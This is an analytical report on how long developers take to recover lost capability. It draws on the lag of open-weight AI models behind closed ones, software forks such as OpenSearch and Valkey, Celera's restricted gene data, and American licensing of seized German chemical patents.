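Open-weight models have matched or passed closed ones on some skills while remaining far behind on others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 1,679 on a ranking of web interface coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5's 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But it solved only about 39% of problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. A web developer who lost access to Fable 5 might therefore have found K3 a full replacement, but a mathematician would not have.

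The same split appears within cybersecurity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to work out how to exploit real flaws. On Epoch's combined cyber index, it was six to seven months behind.

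AISI measured short and long tasks separately. It first gave models 70 narrow exercises, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI then tested the models in simulated company networks, one of which required a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these networks as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

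The estimate of a longer lag on the networks is based on fewer tests. AISI also could not tell whether models got stuck because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than AISI's headline range suggests. On the 32-step network, it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. It also warned that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had recorded. Those jumps may partly explain why Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, though the two organisations used different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber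 tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### Does each generation catch up in half the time?

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the boldest claim about the trend, which is that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that opened each one. It uses different benchmarks for each era because old tests become too easy to separate new models.

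| Era | Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

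The first step is close to a halving. The second is close to a halving only if Opus 4.5 is the starting point. Otherwise the lag falls from 8.5 months to six, or about 70% of what it was. Three eras are also very few for a trend, and the result depends heavily on the middle one.

Cloutier and colleagues' figure of 8.5 months is based on the updated version of R1. The original came out only 4.3 months after o1-preview, but it fell 12.1 points short on their combined score. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a private test called WeirdML, also reports that the original R1 did not fully catch up. The 17-benchmark analysis, however, counted each score level separately, and R1 crossed several of o1-preview's levels on the day it was released. If 4.3 months is the right figure for the reasoning era, the lag fell from 17 months to 4.3 and then rose to between 4.8 and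 6, so it did not halve steadily.

Other data also suggest that the gap opens and closes. Mozilla estimated, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, that closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, but that the lead had since grown again to 3.3 points. Cloutier and colleagues describe the same cycle, in which a closed laboratory jumps ahead and others work out what it did. They claim that the cycles are getting shorter, which is compatible with a gap that sometimes widens.

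Extrapolating has worked badly so far. Dborin, in *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, predicted that a frontier open-source model would be released on 3 December 2026. On that very day, by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 93 days behind. Mozilla's figures imply a later date. It calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, and open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month:

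0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

Open-weight models would match closed ones in the summer of 2027 only if both rates held for a year, and the gap's history gives little reason to expect the rates to hold.

All of these calculations start at a closed model's release, but its maker has the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for the model behind Fable 5. Measured from the end of training, open-weight models are several months further behind than the published lags.

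### Who is doing the catching up

A few well-funded laboratories set these records. Nearly all of the largest and strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from China, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on work by the analyst firm RedMonk. According to the same report, a Chinese state fund of about $8 billion is among the backers of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

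Some open-weight developers may also have used the closed models they were trying to match. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports complaints about Chinese laboratories distilling American models. Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributed. To the extent that it did, the lag measures how fast a rich laboratory catches up while it can still query the closed model. A developer who has lost access altogether is in a much worse position.

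A strong open-weight model is not always available to download when its maker announces it. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it opened hosted access, and Meta took 96 days with Llama 3.1. RedMonk found that these delays were getting longer overall and that the reasons for them were shifting from safety reviews to business decisions. Measuring the lag only up to the announcement therefore understates the wait for anyone who needs the weights.

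Developers who have a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the smallest recommended set-up is eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Small developers can instead buy access from a cloud company, almost any of which can host an open-weight model. One outside host charged $0.18 per million tokens for a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek sold for $0.28.

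### The lag as a limit on recovery

There is a good argument that the lag is an upper limit on how long excluded developers go without use capability. Once a downloadable model matches a closed one, developers can do the same work with it, even if the closed model's owner never restores their access. If open-weight models are four months behind, developers should be excluded from any given level of capability for about four months at most.

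The argument holds up fairly well if the limit is longer than four months. That figure comes from public tests and a generous definition of a match, so eight to ten months is safer for general work. RedMonk estimates a similar lag of five to eight months for practical usefulness. It took the closed models of November 2025 as the point at which AI became much more useful, and judged that open-weight models had reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest. For developers who must run a model on their own consumer hardware, a 2025 estimate listed by Epoch suggests a lag of about a year.

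The limit does not hold for skills in which open-weight models are especially weak, such as research mathematics. It also depends on a few companies continuing to release their weights, and on governments allowing people to use them. Meta moved from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and in July 2026 the White House suggested that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models. The limit also applies only to a fixed level of capability. A developer who permanently loses access can regain by autumn the capability that the best closed models had the previous winter, but is still behind competitors who have the newest closed model.

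The limit had no effect during the suspension of Fable 5 because Anthropic restored the model before any open-weight model had matched it. GLM-5.2 was still 9 points behind on Artificial Analysis's index.

The lag is better treated as a lower limit on how long excluded developers need to regain the ability to build a comparable model themselves. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full data recipe, so developers who download one still can't train its equal. If laboratories with large budgets, experienced staff and perhaps the closed model's outputs need four months or more to match it, a developer with none of these should need longer.

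Narrow skills can be exceptions. The s1 group made quick gains in mathematics, for example, but relied on Gemini's worked solutions and a strong base model. The lower limit is more reliable for a model of the same general quality, though the true time can be much longer. DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics in just over four months, but in about the same time Hugging Face finished only the first of its three steps towards rebuilding R1.

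## Software forks whose original project reopened

In 2021 the company behind Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, stopped offering it under an open-source licence. Outsiders copied the last open version and developed it separately as OpenSearch, and three years later the company restored an open licence. Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, went through the same sequence in 2024 and 2025. Both projects closed and reopened on exact dates, and public records show who wrote code for each project and its fork. The forks gave excluded developers a working substitute within weeks or months, but there is little sign that reopening brought them back to the original projects.

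### What the new licences took away

An open-source licence lets anyone use, change and sell a program. Cloud companies such as Amazon sold Elasticsearch and Redis as hosted services, competing with Elastic and Redis Ltd, the smaller companies that owned the programs. Those two companies switched to licences that still let people read the code but restricted competitors from selling it as a service.

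The new licences let most users carry on as before. They mainly excluded the cloud companies, businesses that accept only open-source software, and outside programmers who did not want to work on another company's proprietary product. The licences did not cover versions already public, so anyone could fork the last open one.

Most restricted projects never get a lasting fork. In *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, Foster (2024) counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences since 2018, but found lasting forks of only five. The developers excluded from Elasticsearch and Redis therefore coped unusually well. Foster works for CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that measures the health of open-source communities.

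| Event | Elasticsearch and OpenSearch | Redis and Valkey |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive licence begins | 3 February 2021 | 20 March 2024 |
| Fork goes public | 12 April 2021 | 28 March 2024 |
| First release of the fork for everyday use | 12 July 2021 | Around mid-April 2024 |
| Owner announces an open licence again | 29 August 2024 | 1 May 2025 |

The recovery lag, counted from the licence change, was 159 days for OpenSearch and about four weeks for Valkey. Elasticsearch was under restrictive licences for almost 43 months and Redis for just over 13 months.

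### Elasticsearch and OpenSearch

Elasticsearch had few outside contributors to lose. Foster counted 67 Elastic employees and three outsiders who each made at least ten commits (saved code changes) in the year before the licence change. There were 65 employees and two outsiders in the following year, and 99 employees and one outsider in the last year before the reopening.

Amazon started OpenSearch and ran it alone at first. Only nine of the fork's contributors had worked on Elasticsearch in the year before its license changed, and five of those were Amazon employees. One of the nine had worked for Elastic until shortly before joining Amazon in November 2020. In OpenSearch's first year, seven Amazon employees and two outsiders made ten or more commits. By 2023–24, 40 Amazon employees and six outsiders did, but one person at the software company Aiven wrote about three quarters of the code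 the six added.

Amazon still had a smaller team than Elastic after copying its code. Foster's percentages imply that OpenSearch, Amazon's fork, received about 720 commits in its first year, roughly 12% as many as Elasticsearch received in its first year under the new licence. By 2023–24 the figure had risen to about 24%. These percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because the Elasticsearch repository also contains Elastic's commercial features.

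In September 2024, less than three weeks after Elastic announced the reopening, Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. A year later, OpenSearch reported over 3,300 contributors from more than 400 organisations. An AWS director said active contributors had grown 46% in six months, according to TFiR. These figures come from people promoting the project, but they suggest that OpenSearch kept growing after Elasticsearch reopened. The contributor total can't be compared with Foster's 46 people because it has no similar threshold.

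### Redis and Valkey

Redis depended much more on outsiders. In the year before the licence change, 12 outsiders made 54% of the commits, while six employees made 28%. (Foster set the threshold at five commits for this project.) The outsiders worked for companies including Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. Employees added far more lines of code, but Foster notes that a few very large changes inflate their figure.

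Two of the project's five core team members, Madelyn Olson of Amazon and Zhao Zhao of Alibaba, were also outsiders. DevClass' *One year ago Redis changed its license* reports that Olson learned she was no longer a maintainer when the company deleted her from its governance page. She and Zhao began organising a fork. Contributors from six companies launched Valkey through the Linux Foundation eight days after the licence change, and the first release followed about three weeks later, according to Valkey's *Documentation*.

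In the six months after the change, no outsider made five or more commits to Redis. A few former contributors made one to three, probably to finish work already under way. Employees made up for some of the loss, with 154 commits in those six months compared with 164 in the whole year before. Total commits were still about 30% below the earlier rate, as calculated from Foster's percentages.

*Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) reports that 52 people from 13 companies made at least five commits to Valkey in its first year. Of these people, 22 had contributed to Redis before. The fork therefore took over most of the outside expertise and soon had more newcomers than veterans.

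### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure, is the contrasting case because it has not reopened. Its owner, HashiCorp, restricted the licence on 10 August 2023. Opponents announced a fork, OpenTofu, 15 days later and launched it under the Linux Foundation on 5 September. Foster's timeline from March 2026 lists no return to an open licence.

None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform, so they had to learn the code. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider, but only 31 people from 11 organisations did most of the work in the first year. Employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the added code. A fork can evidently survive without the original's developers if some companies need it enough to pay for the work.

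Terraform lost too few outsiders to be a good comparison for the effect of reopening. Only two outsiders had made five or more commits in the year before the change, and two did so in the year after. Redis is the only one of the three original projects with a substantial group of outsiders who could have come back.

### What a fork keeps and what it must rebuild

A fork starts with a complete working program. Valkey began from Redis 7.2.4 and OpenSearch from Elasticsearch 7.10.2, both under their original open licences. OpenSearch's developers also copied the record of past changes, which showed who had written each part. According to Techzine, applications that used only open-source Redis commands could switch to Valkey without changes.

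Amazon's team nevertheless needed almost six months to make OpenSearch ready for everyday use. It started on 21 January 2021, before the new licence took effect, because Elastic had announced the change in advance. By 12 April it had made over 650 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review) and deleted almost 4.8 million lines, without adding a feature or fixing a bug. OpenSearch's developers described the work in a forum post:

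- They removed X-Pack, Elastic's set of commercial features. One command deleted the folder, but the program would no longer build because other parts still referred to it.
- They set up their own automated testing, since the tests and packaging had relied on servers run by Elastic.
- They switched off the code that sent usage data to Elastic.
- They changed the name throughout, which broke the program again and took about two weeks to sort out.

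Three months before the 1.0 release, the code was still alpha quality and unsuitable for production use, according to AWS's *Introducing OpenSearch*. Developers spent part of those three months on testing, build systems and a way for existing users to upgrade, according to AWS's *OpenSearch 1.0 launches*. OpenSearch's *1.0 is released!* (2021) gives the release date as 12 July.

Valkey was faster than OpenSearch partly because its founders already maintained Redis. Its first release, 7.2.5, also changed little from Redis 7.2.4, while OpenSearch 1.0 added several features, so the two lags cover somewhat different amounts of work.

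A fork also needs a way to make decisions. Valkey's founders modeled their governance on Redis's old governance page but applied it differently. In a conference talk that DevClass covered, Olson recalled that Redis's core team had met in private and that the company often simply announced outcomes at those meetings. Valkey's technical meetings are open to anyone.

Some work that had stalled at Redis went ahead under the new arrangement. Amazon had offered Redis a feature that shows which parts of a database are busiest. Redis rejected it, so Amazon maintained it privately until Valkey accepted it as one of its first additions. Redis later built a similar feature.

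### What a project loses when people leave

The original projects lost people, and research on other projects indicates the usual effect of such losses. In *How Does Core Contributor Disengagement Impact Open Source Project Activity?*, Chen, Stol and colleagues (2026) examined 50,804 GitHub projects. They defined core contributors as those responsible for the top 80% of a project's commits, and counted a person as gone after more than a year without a commit. They identified 95,958 departure events, some involving several people in the same week.

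Like the studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the paper uses difference-in-differences, comparing each project that lost someone with up to five similar projects. Over the 12 weeks after a departure, the projects that lost people accepted about 10% fewer pull requests than expected. The share of pull requests accepted fell by only about 0.3%. Accepted pull requests went through about 4% faster, perhaps because the remaining team concentrated on easy ones.

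Activity fell more when the person who left had made a large share of the commits. It fell less when a long-standing contributor left, but those departures were associated with longer waits for approval. Chen and colleagues interpret the longer waits as a sign of lost know-how, though the evidence for this is indirect. The paper is also inconsistent about approval times, since one of its summaries describes approvals as still speeding up when long-standing contributors leave.

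Redis's 30% fall in commits was larger than the typical 10% loss, as one would expect when a dozen important contributors leave together, but the two figures measure different things. The 10% figure also covers only the first 12 weeks, so it can't show how long a project takes to recover or whether it gains anything if the same people return.

### Did contributors come back to Redis?

Visser (2025), in *Community Erosion Post License Change*, looked at Redis about seven months after it reopened. In the four months before the Valkey fork, 24 people had contributed at least one commit. In the following year, nine made none, two contributed at a lower rate and 13 at a higher rate. The increases came from Redis employees. Visser works for Percona, which helps maintain Valkey, but he took the data from public records.

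Olson, Binbin Zhu of Tencent and Viktor Söderqvist of Ericsson were among the outsiders who stopped or cut back. By November 2025 these three had made 622 commits to Valkey. The most active outsider Visser names at Redis had made 12 commits since the fork, and Visser doesn't say how many came after the reopening. He concludes that employees do most of the work on Redis.

RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) compared Redis and Valkey again in April 2026, 11 months after the reopening. Redis Ltd. still dominated Redis's development, while many outsiders made small contributions. Valkey received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025, and its contributors came from many more organisations. Amazon and Google, which support Valkey, are RedMonk customers and Redis Ltd. is not, but the comparison relies mainly on public commit data.

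Visser overstates Valkey's 2025 lead over Redis in pull requests. He reports monthly averages of 80 for Valkey and 42 for Redis, or "almost double". But his totals for the year to mid-November are 865 and 537, so Redis averaged about 50 a month and Valkey's lead was about 60%. His Redis average seems to include 2024.

Neither source separately counts people who left Redis and then returned. Foster found that regular outside contributors fell from 12 to none, and calculating a recovery share would require repeating that count for the period after May 2025. Valkey's growth doesn't show whether people went back to Redis, because newcomers could hide some departures. However, a large return would probably have been visible in the organisations contributing to Redis by April 2026, and RedMonk found no sign of one.

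Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), who created Redis in 2009 and stopped maintaining it in 2020, did come back. He rejoined the company as an employee in late 2024 and had made 146 commits by November 2025. The open licence can't explain his return, which came about five months before the reopening. If anything, he helped bring about the reopening by advising the company on the licence change.

No comparable count of Elasticsearch contributors seems to exist for the period after August 2024. ITPro reports that Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, expected the open licence to bring more engagement and wider adoption. Any return of former contributors would be small, since few outsiders had worked on the code regularly.

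Counts of Valkey's contributors depend heavily on how "contributor" is defined. Visser's figure rose from 18 in the first month to 49 by late 2025. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports more than 225 over two years, and Valkey (2026) reports 346 for 2025 alone, including people who only reported a problem. None of these figures can be compared with Foster's 12 outsiders at Redis.

### Why the reopening attracted so few

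Neither company had wanted its biggest outside users back on the old terms. In Elastic's announcement, Banon wrote that Amazon's hosted version had confused the market. He had known that a restrictive licence would lead to a fork, and he thought the plan had worked. Amazon was now committed to OpenSearch, so Elastic felt safe offering an open licence again. Trollope (2025), Redis's chief executive, makes a similar case in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*. Trollope writes that the restriction achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but hurt the company's relationship with the community.

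Many of the outside contributors worked for those cloud companies, so Redis was unlikely to keep them after driving their employers away. This probably explains their departure better than any detail of the new licence.

Redis also reopened under a different licence from the one it had given up. Both Redis and Elastic chose the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to publish the changes. Many large companies have historically avoided the licence for this reason, according to RedMonk's Stephen O'Grady, quoted by TechTarget. Elastic added the AGPL only for the free part of its code, according to its press release. Redis went further in one respect by moving features it had previously distributed separately, under another licence, into the open program.

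The AGPL made the restored access one-sided for Valkey. Valkey uses the more permissive BSD licence, so Redis can copy Valkey's code, but Valkey can't add Redis's new code without changing its own licence. Valkey's developers can read what Redis did after the split and write their own version. This is slower than copying, and it leaves each project with work the other lacks.

Valkey's supporters also doubted that the reopening would last. Redis Ltd. had promised in 2018 that the database would always remain under the BSD licence, but broke that promise six years later. Techzine reports that contributors to Redis still sign an agreement that lets the company change the licence again. Olson told The Stack that Valkey's developers wanted to carry on "without the threat of another license shift."

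*Why Memory Components Fail* (2026), a study of licence changes in data software, supports their concern. It finds that no type of licence protects a project by itself, and that ownership of the code matters more. Thousands of people hold the copyright in the database PostgreSQL, so no company can restrict it. By that standard Valkey's supporters have a good argument, though Redis Ltd. would have to consider that a second restriction could produce another fork.

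A Valkey maintainer who returned to Redis would also have given up a say in Valkey's direction, whereas developers who switched AI models in June 2026 could often switch back by changing a line of code. Foster cites earlier research in which forks and their originals usually diverged, with different maintainers and little contact. By the time Redis reopened, Valkey had its own releases, features and users, and its developers had little left to regain by returning.

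### Source code and model weights

Software forks give an optimistic picture of recovery for AI developers. Programmers write and change a program through its source code, so a team that has all of it can find out why a feature behaves as it does, alter it and produce a new version at little cost. OpenTofu's contributors could do this within a year, even though they had never worked on Terraform.

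Developers can't fork model weights the way they fork software, because they can't rebuild the weights without the training data and code. When Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, outsiders kept the last Llama weights, much as Amazon had kept Elasticsearch 7.10.2. Amazon could develop the next version from that code, but Llama's users lacked the data to train a successor in the same way. Developers who had only used a hosted model would have no weights to copy.

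Among AI models, full releases such as Ai2's Olmo 3 come closest to software that outsiders can fork. But training each new version from scratch is expensive, so volunteers could take over the files and still be unable to continue the project.

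## Celera's gene data and German chemical patents

The data on restored access to AI systems cover short periods. The only study of Italian developers after ChatGPT's return followed them for four weeks, and the usage figures for Fable 5 cover about two months. Two cases from outside AI have much longer records. From 2001 to 2003, the American company Celera restricted the use of its data on human genes, and an economist traced research on those genes until 2009. After the First World War, American firms obtained licences to patents that the US government had seized from German chemical companies, and patent records show what American inventors did over the next two decades.

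Most researchers who wanted Celera's data knew what to do with it, whereas the chemical firms had the legal right to use a process but often didn't know how to run it.

### Celera's restrictions

Sequencing a gene means reading the order of the chemical units in that stretch of DNA. The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort that began in 1990, required its laboratories from 1996 to post new sequences online within 24 hours, free for anyone to use. Celera started sequencing in 1999, published an incomplete draft of the genome in February 2001 and then stopped. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Celera's restrictions on a gene had no effect once the public version appeared, so they lasted at most about two years.

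The restrictions were also partial. Anyone could look up the data on Celera's website or order a free DVD, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. But users could not pass the data on, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although everyone knew the same data would be free by 2003. These terms were closer to those of DeepMind's non-commercial release of AlphaFold 3 than to a ban.

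### Fewer publications and fewer tests

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured how the restrictions affected later research. She compared 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001. For each gene, she counted publications about its links to diseases and other traits and checked whether any laboratory in a large directory offered a diagnostic test based on it.

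| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| A well-established link to a trait | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Some of this gap would have existed anyway. The public project had targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were probably less promising on average. Scientists had also published less about them before 2001. When Williams adjusted for the number of publications on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000, the gap in publications fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

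She puts the overall shortfall at 20% to 30%. The 1.4-point gap in diagnostic tests falls within that range, at 23% of the average for all genes, but the adjusted gap in publications is only 15% of the average. Her unadjusted figures imply that the restrictions reduced publications by about 1,400 and tests by about 40. With the adjusted gaps, the reductions are about 550 publications and 24 tests.

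### What recovered and what did not

The adjustment could still miss differences between the two sets of genes, so Williams also compared each Celera gene with itself over time. While the restrictions applied, a gene had about 0.11 fewer publications a year, a large difference given the average of 0.24. Publications rose in the first year after the gene became free and stayed near the new level until 2009. Murray and colleagues (2008), whom Williams cites, found a similar response with genetically engineered mice. Citations to papers about the mice rose by 20% to 40% after DuPont's restrictions on them ended.

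Publications on Celera's genes did not surge when the data became free and then fall back. Researchers had apparently not been holding back finished papers until then, and they did not do extra work afterwards to make up for lost time.

Williams's last test compares the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced again in 2002 with the other 635, which it sequenced again in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes had to wait until 2003. Yearly publications on the two groups soon converged, but the share of genes with a known link to a trait stayed lower in the group that had waited longer.

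Suppose researchers link 5 of every 100 genes to a trait each year once the data are free, and one group of 100 genes is released a year before another. When the second group is released, the first has 5 links and the second has none. A year later, they have 10 and 5. Research now proceeds at the same pace in both groups, but the second stays 5 links behind unless researchers work faster on it.

The recovery lag therefore depends on the measure. The yearly flow of research picked up within a year of free access, but accumulated knowledge about the later group was still behind in 2008, five years after its release. Williams could not reject the hypothesis that each extra year of restriction caused a permanent loss of one year of research. Her data can't prove this, though, because the gap between the groups was statistically significant in only four of the eight years from 2002 to 2009, and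 in two of those only at the 10% level.

### Why researchers stayed away and did not catch up

Williams gives several reasons why even light restrictions discourage people. A company that developed a test and then asked Celera for a licence had already spent its money, so it had a weak bargaining position. It could have negotiated before developing the test, but only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals are negotiated that early. Doing so also meant revealing the idea to Celera, which was developing its own gene-based products. Academics had formal permission to use the data but were unsure what that permission covered. One scientist told Williams she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

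These reasons explain why output was low during the restrictions better than they explain why it didn't catch up afterward. The most likely explanation for the failure to catch up is that laboratories have limited staff and money, and many had started on other genes. Surveys of biomedical researchers suggest that restricted access changes which projects they choose.

If so, some of the research missing from Celera's genes went into other genes. Williams acknowledges that her estimates can't separate such a shift from an overall fall in research. She also compares what happened to Celera's genes with what would have happened if they had always been public. Without Celera, however, nobody would have had those sequences in 2001, and many observers thought its competition had sped up the public project. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether Celera held back genetics as a whole, but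 much better evidence on what happens to a restricted resource once the restriction ends.

### American licences for German patents

Before the First World War, Germany supplied nearly all the synthetic dyes used in the United States. Most American dye makers only did the final processing of chemicals imported from Germany. Britain's naval blockade cut off the supply in 1915, and prices soared. In 1917 Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, and in November 1918 it extended the act to let the government confiscate all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation, a non-profit, then licensed 727 of more than 4,500 chemical patents to 326 American firms. It issued most of the licences between 1919 and 1922.

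In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Moser and Voena tested whether licensing German patents to American firms increased American invention. They used difference-in-differences, the same method as the Italian ChatGPT studies. They sorted almost 130,000 US patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry. In 336 of these fields, American firms had licensed at least one German patent. After 1918, American inventors obtained 24% to 40% more patents a year in those fields than the trend in the other fields would predict. The paper's summary gives a figure of about 20%.

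The size of the increase depends on how patents are counted, because the patent office often files one patent under several fields. When Moser and Voena counted only each patent's main field, the increase was 8% and not statistically significant, although fields with more licences still had significantly larger increases. The evidence that licensing caused the increase is firmer, because French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no similar rise in the same fields.

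The increase came slowly. It first became statistically significant among patents granted in 1927, which inventors had applied for around 1924. The full effect appeared in the early 1930s, among inventions dating from about 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after the government had issued most of the licences. It lasted for the rest of the 1930s.

Part of the delay arose because firms took licences in fields where Americans were further behind. Americans had produced 85% of earlier patents across all the fields with German patents on offer, but only 50% in the fields where firms took licences.

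A new patent is also a demanding measure of recovery, since a firm can make an existing dye long before it invents a better one. Genesove (2005), in a preliminary draft of *Information Diffusion and Entry*, examined 508 dyes that the United States imported in 1914. American firms were making about a quarter of them by 1917, before they had any licences. The six to nine years are therefore how long firms took to contribute new inventions in quantity, and production of the simpler products resumed much earlier.

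### Patents without the people who knew the process

A lack of know-how held American firms back more than patents did. Genesove found that older dyes were more likely to be in production by 1917, whereas patent protection made no detectable difference. He estimates that a dye discovered one year later than another cost 21% to 27% more to develop, which he attributes to knowledge of how to make a dye spreading gradually after its discovery. The exact percentages are uncertain because he used imports as a stand-in for expected profits, but the estimate fits the historical accounts.

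The clearest example is the Winthrop Chemical Company, which acquired Bayer's American patents and all its production machinery. According to a history that Moser and Voena quote, Winthrop could not work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody else knew how to run the machines. *Sterling Drug Inc*, a company history, reports that Winthrop's parent company, Sterling, gave Bayer half of Winthrop's stock in 1923 in exchange for manufacturing information. Grasselli, another American firm, had bought Bayer's dye plants and patents. The following year it formed a joint venture with Bayer, to which Bayer contributed mainly its technical knowledge.

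DuPont, which had made a fortune from wartime explosives, tried to buy the know-how before the licences existed. From the end of 1916 it paid the British firm Levinstein £25,000 a year for everything Levinstein knew about dyes, including what it had learned from a plant that Britain had seized from the German company Hoechst. DuPont employees spent two months in England and later produced a 400-page memo of recipes, but the company's first batches of indigo still came out green.

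DuPont then hired about ten German chemists, one of them for $25,000 a year, an enormous salary at the time. Germany issued arrest warrants for some of them on charges of betraying trade secrets. In a statement carried by the newspaper report *German Dye Tricks Baffle Americans*, DuPont denied that it had hired them to reveal secrets. It said two of them were there to interpret the seized patents and help put them into practice, because the patent records were often incomplete.

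Some of the omissions were deliberate. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, specified the apparatus, temperatures and pressures but not the details of the catalyst. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. Other details were probably too small for anyone to write down. Kathryn Steen's *Creating a Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry in the United States, 1914-1930* gives the example of managers who needed time to learn that stirring a vat five revolutions a minute faster made a better product.

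In a 1923 court case that tested the patents, a well-trained American chemist failed to make a product from its patent description. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, by Genesove's account, the chemist had only one night, and nobody knows whether he would have succeeded in a month. Moser and Voena describe the product as a gout drug, while Genesove describes it as a dye.

Licences were most useful to firms that worked with them directly. DuPont's own licences raised its patenting in a field about four times as much as other firms' licences did. DuPont may have picked fields that suited it, so the comparison doesn't establish cause, but it fits the idea of absorptive capacity.

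German companies recovered quickly. O'Reilly (2015), reviewing Steen's book *The American Synthetic Organic Chemicals Industry*, writes that within a decade they had regained everything they lost in 1918. Moser and Voena's figures suggest a more limited recovery. In the fields with licences, German inventors obtained 103 US patents in 1930, the same number as in 1911, but their share had fallen from 67% to 37% because others were patenting much more.

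American firms never fully matched the Germans in dyes. Steen notes that the American dye industry depended on tariffs and shrank after those tariffs fell in the 1960s. But the chemistry that firms learned while struggling with dyes helped them succeed with plastics and synthetic fibres such as nylon. A study of dyes alone would have missed much of what they gained.

### Applying the gene case to AI

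Celera's case is closest to AI when developers lack data but already have the skills to use it. A university group that regains access to a data set could probably resume work within months, as geneticists did, without ever making up the lost time. Data of lasting scientific value, such as the protein alignments that OpenFold rebuilt, resembles gene sequences in this respect.

The comparison is weaker for methods and models, because they go out of date. A gene sequence from 2001 was just as useful in 2003. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, a training recipe that returns after two years needs about eight times as much computing as a current one. Developers can skip the old recipe and start from a newer public one. A lost year in AI is therefore less likely to leave a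 permanent gap in what developers can build, though they may still lack the customers and experience that their competitors gained.

### Applying the patent case to AI

DeepSeek's first paper on its reasoning model R1 left out a setting that the company later called crucial, much as BASF's patents left out the catalyst. But the DAPO team matched DeepSeek's result on a smaller model within eight weeks of R1's release, whereas American chemists needed nearly a decade. The team could copy existing software exactly, check its results automatically and learn from other groups' published work, while a chemical firm had to build a plant and its rivals kept their discoveries secret.

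Developers can also use models to help rebuild what is missing, as Li and colleagues did with code, Hugging Face with reasoning examples and OpenFold with protein structures. Winthrop had no comparable tool, because owning Bayer's machines did not help it work out Bayer's processes.

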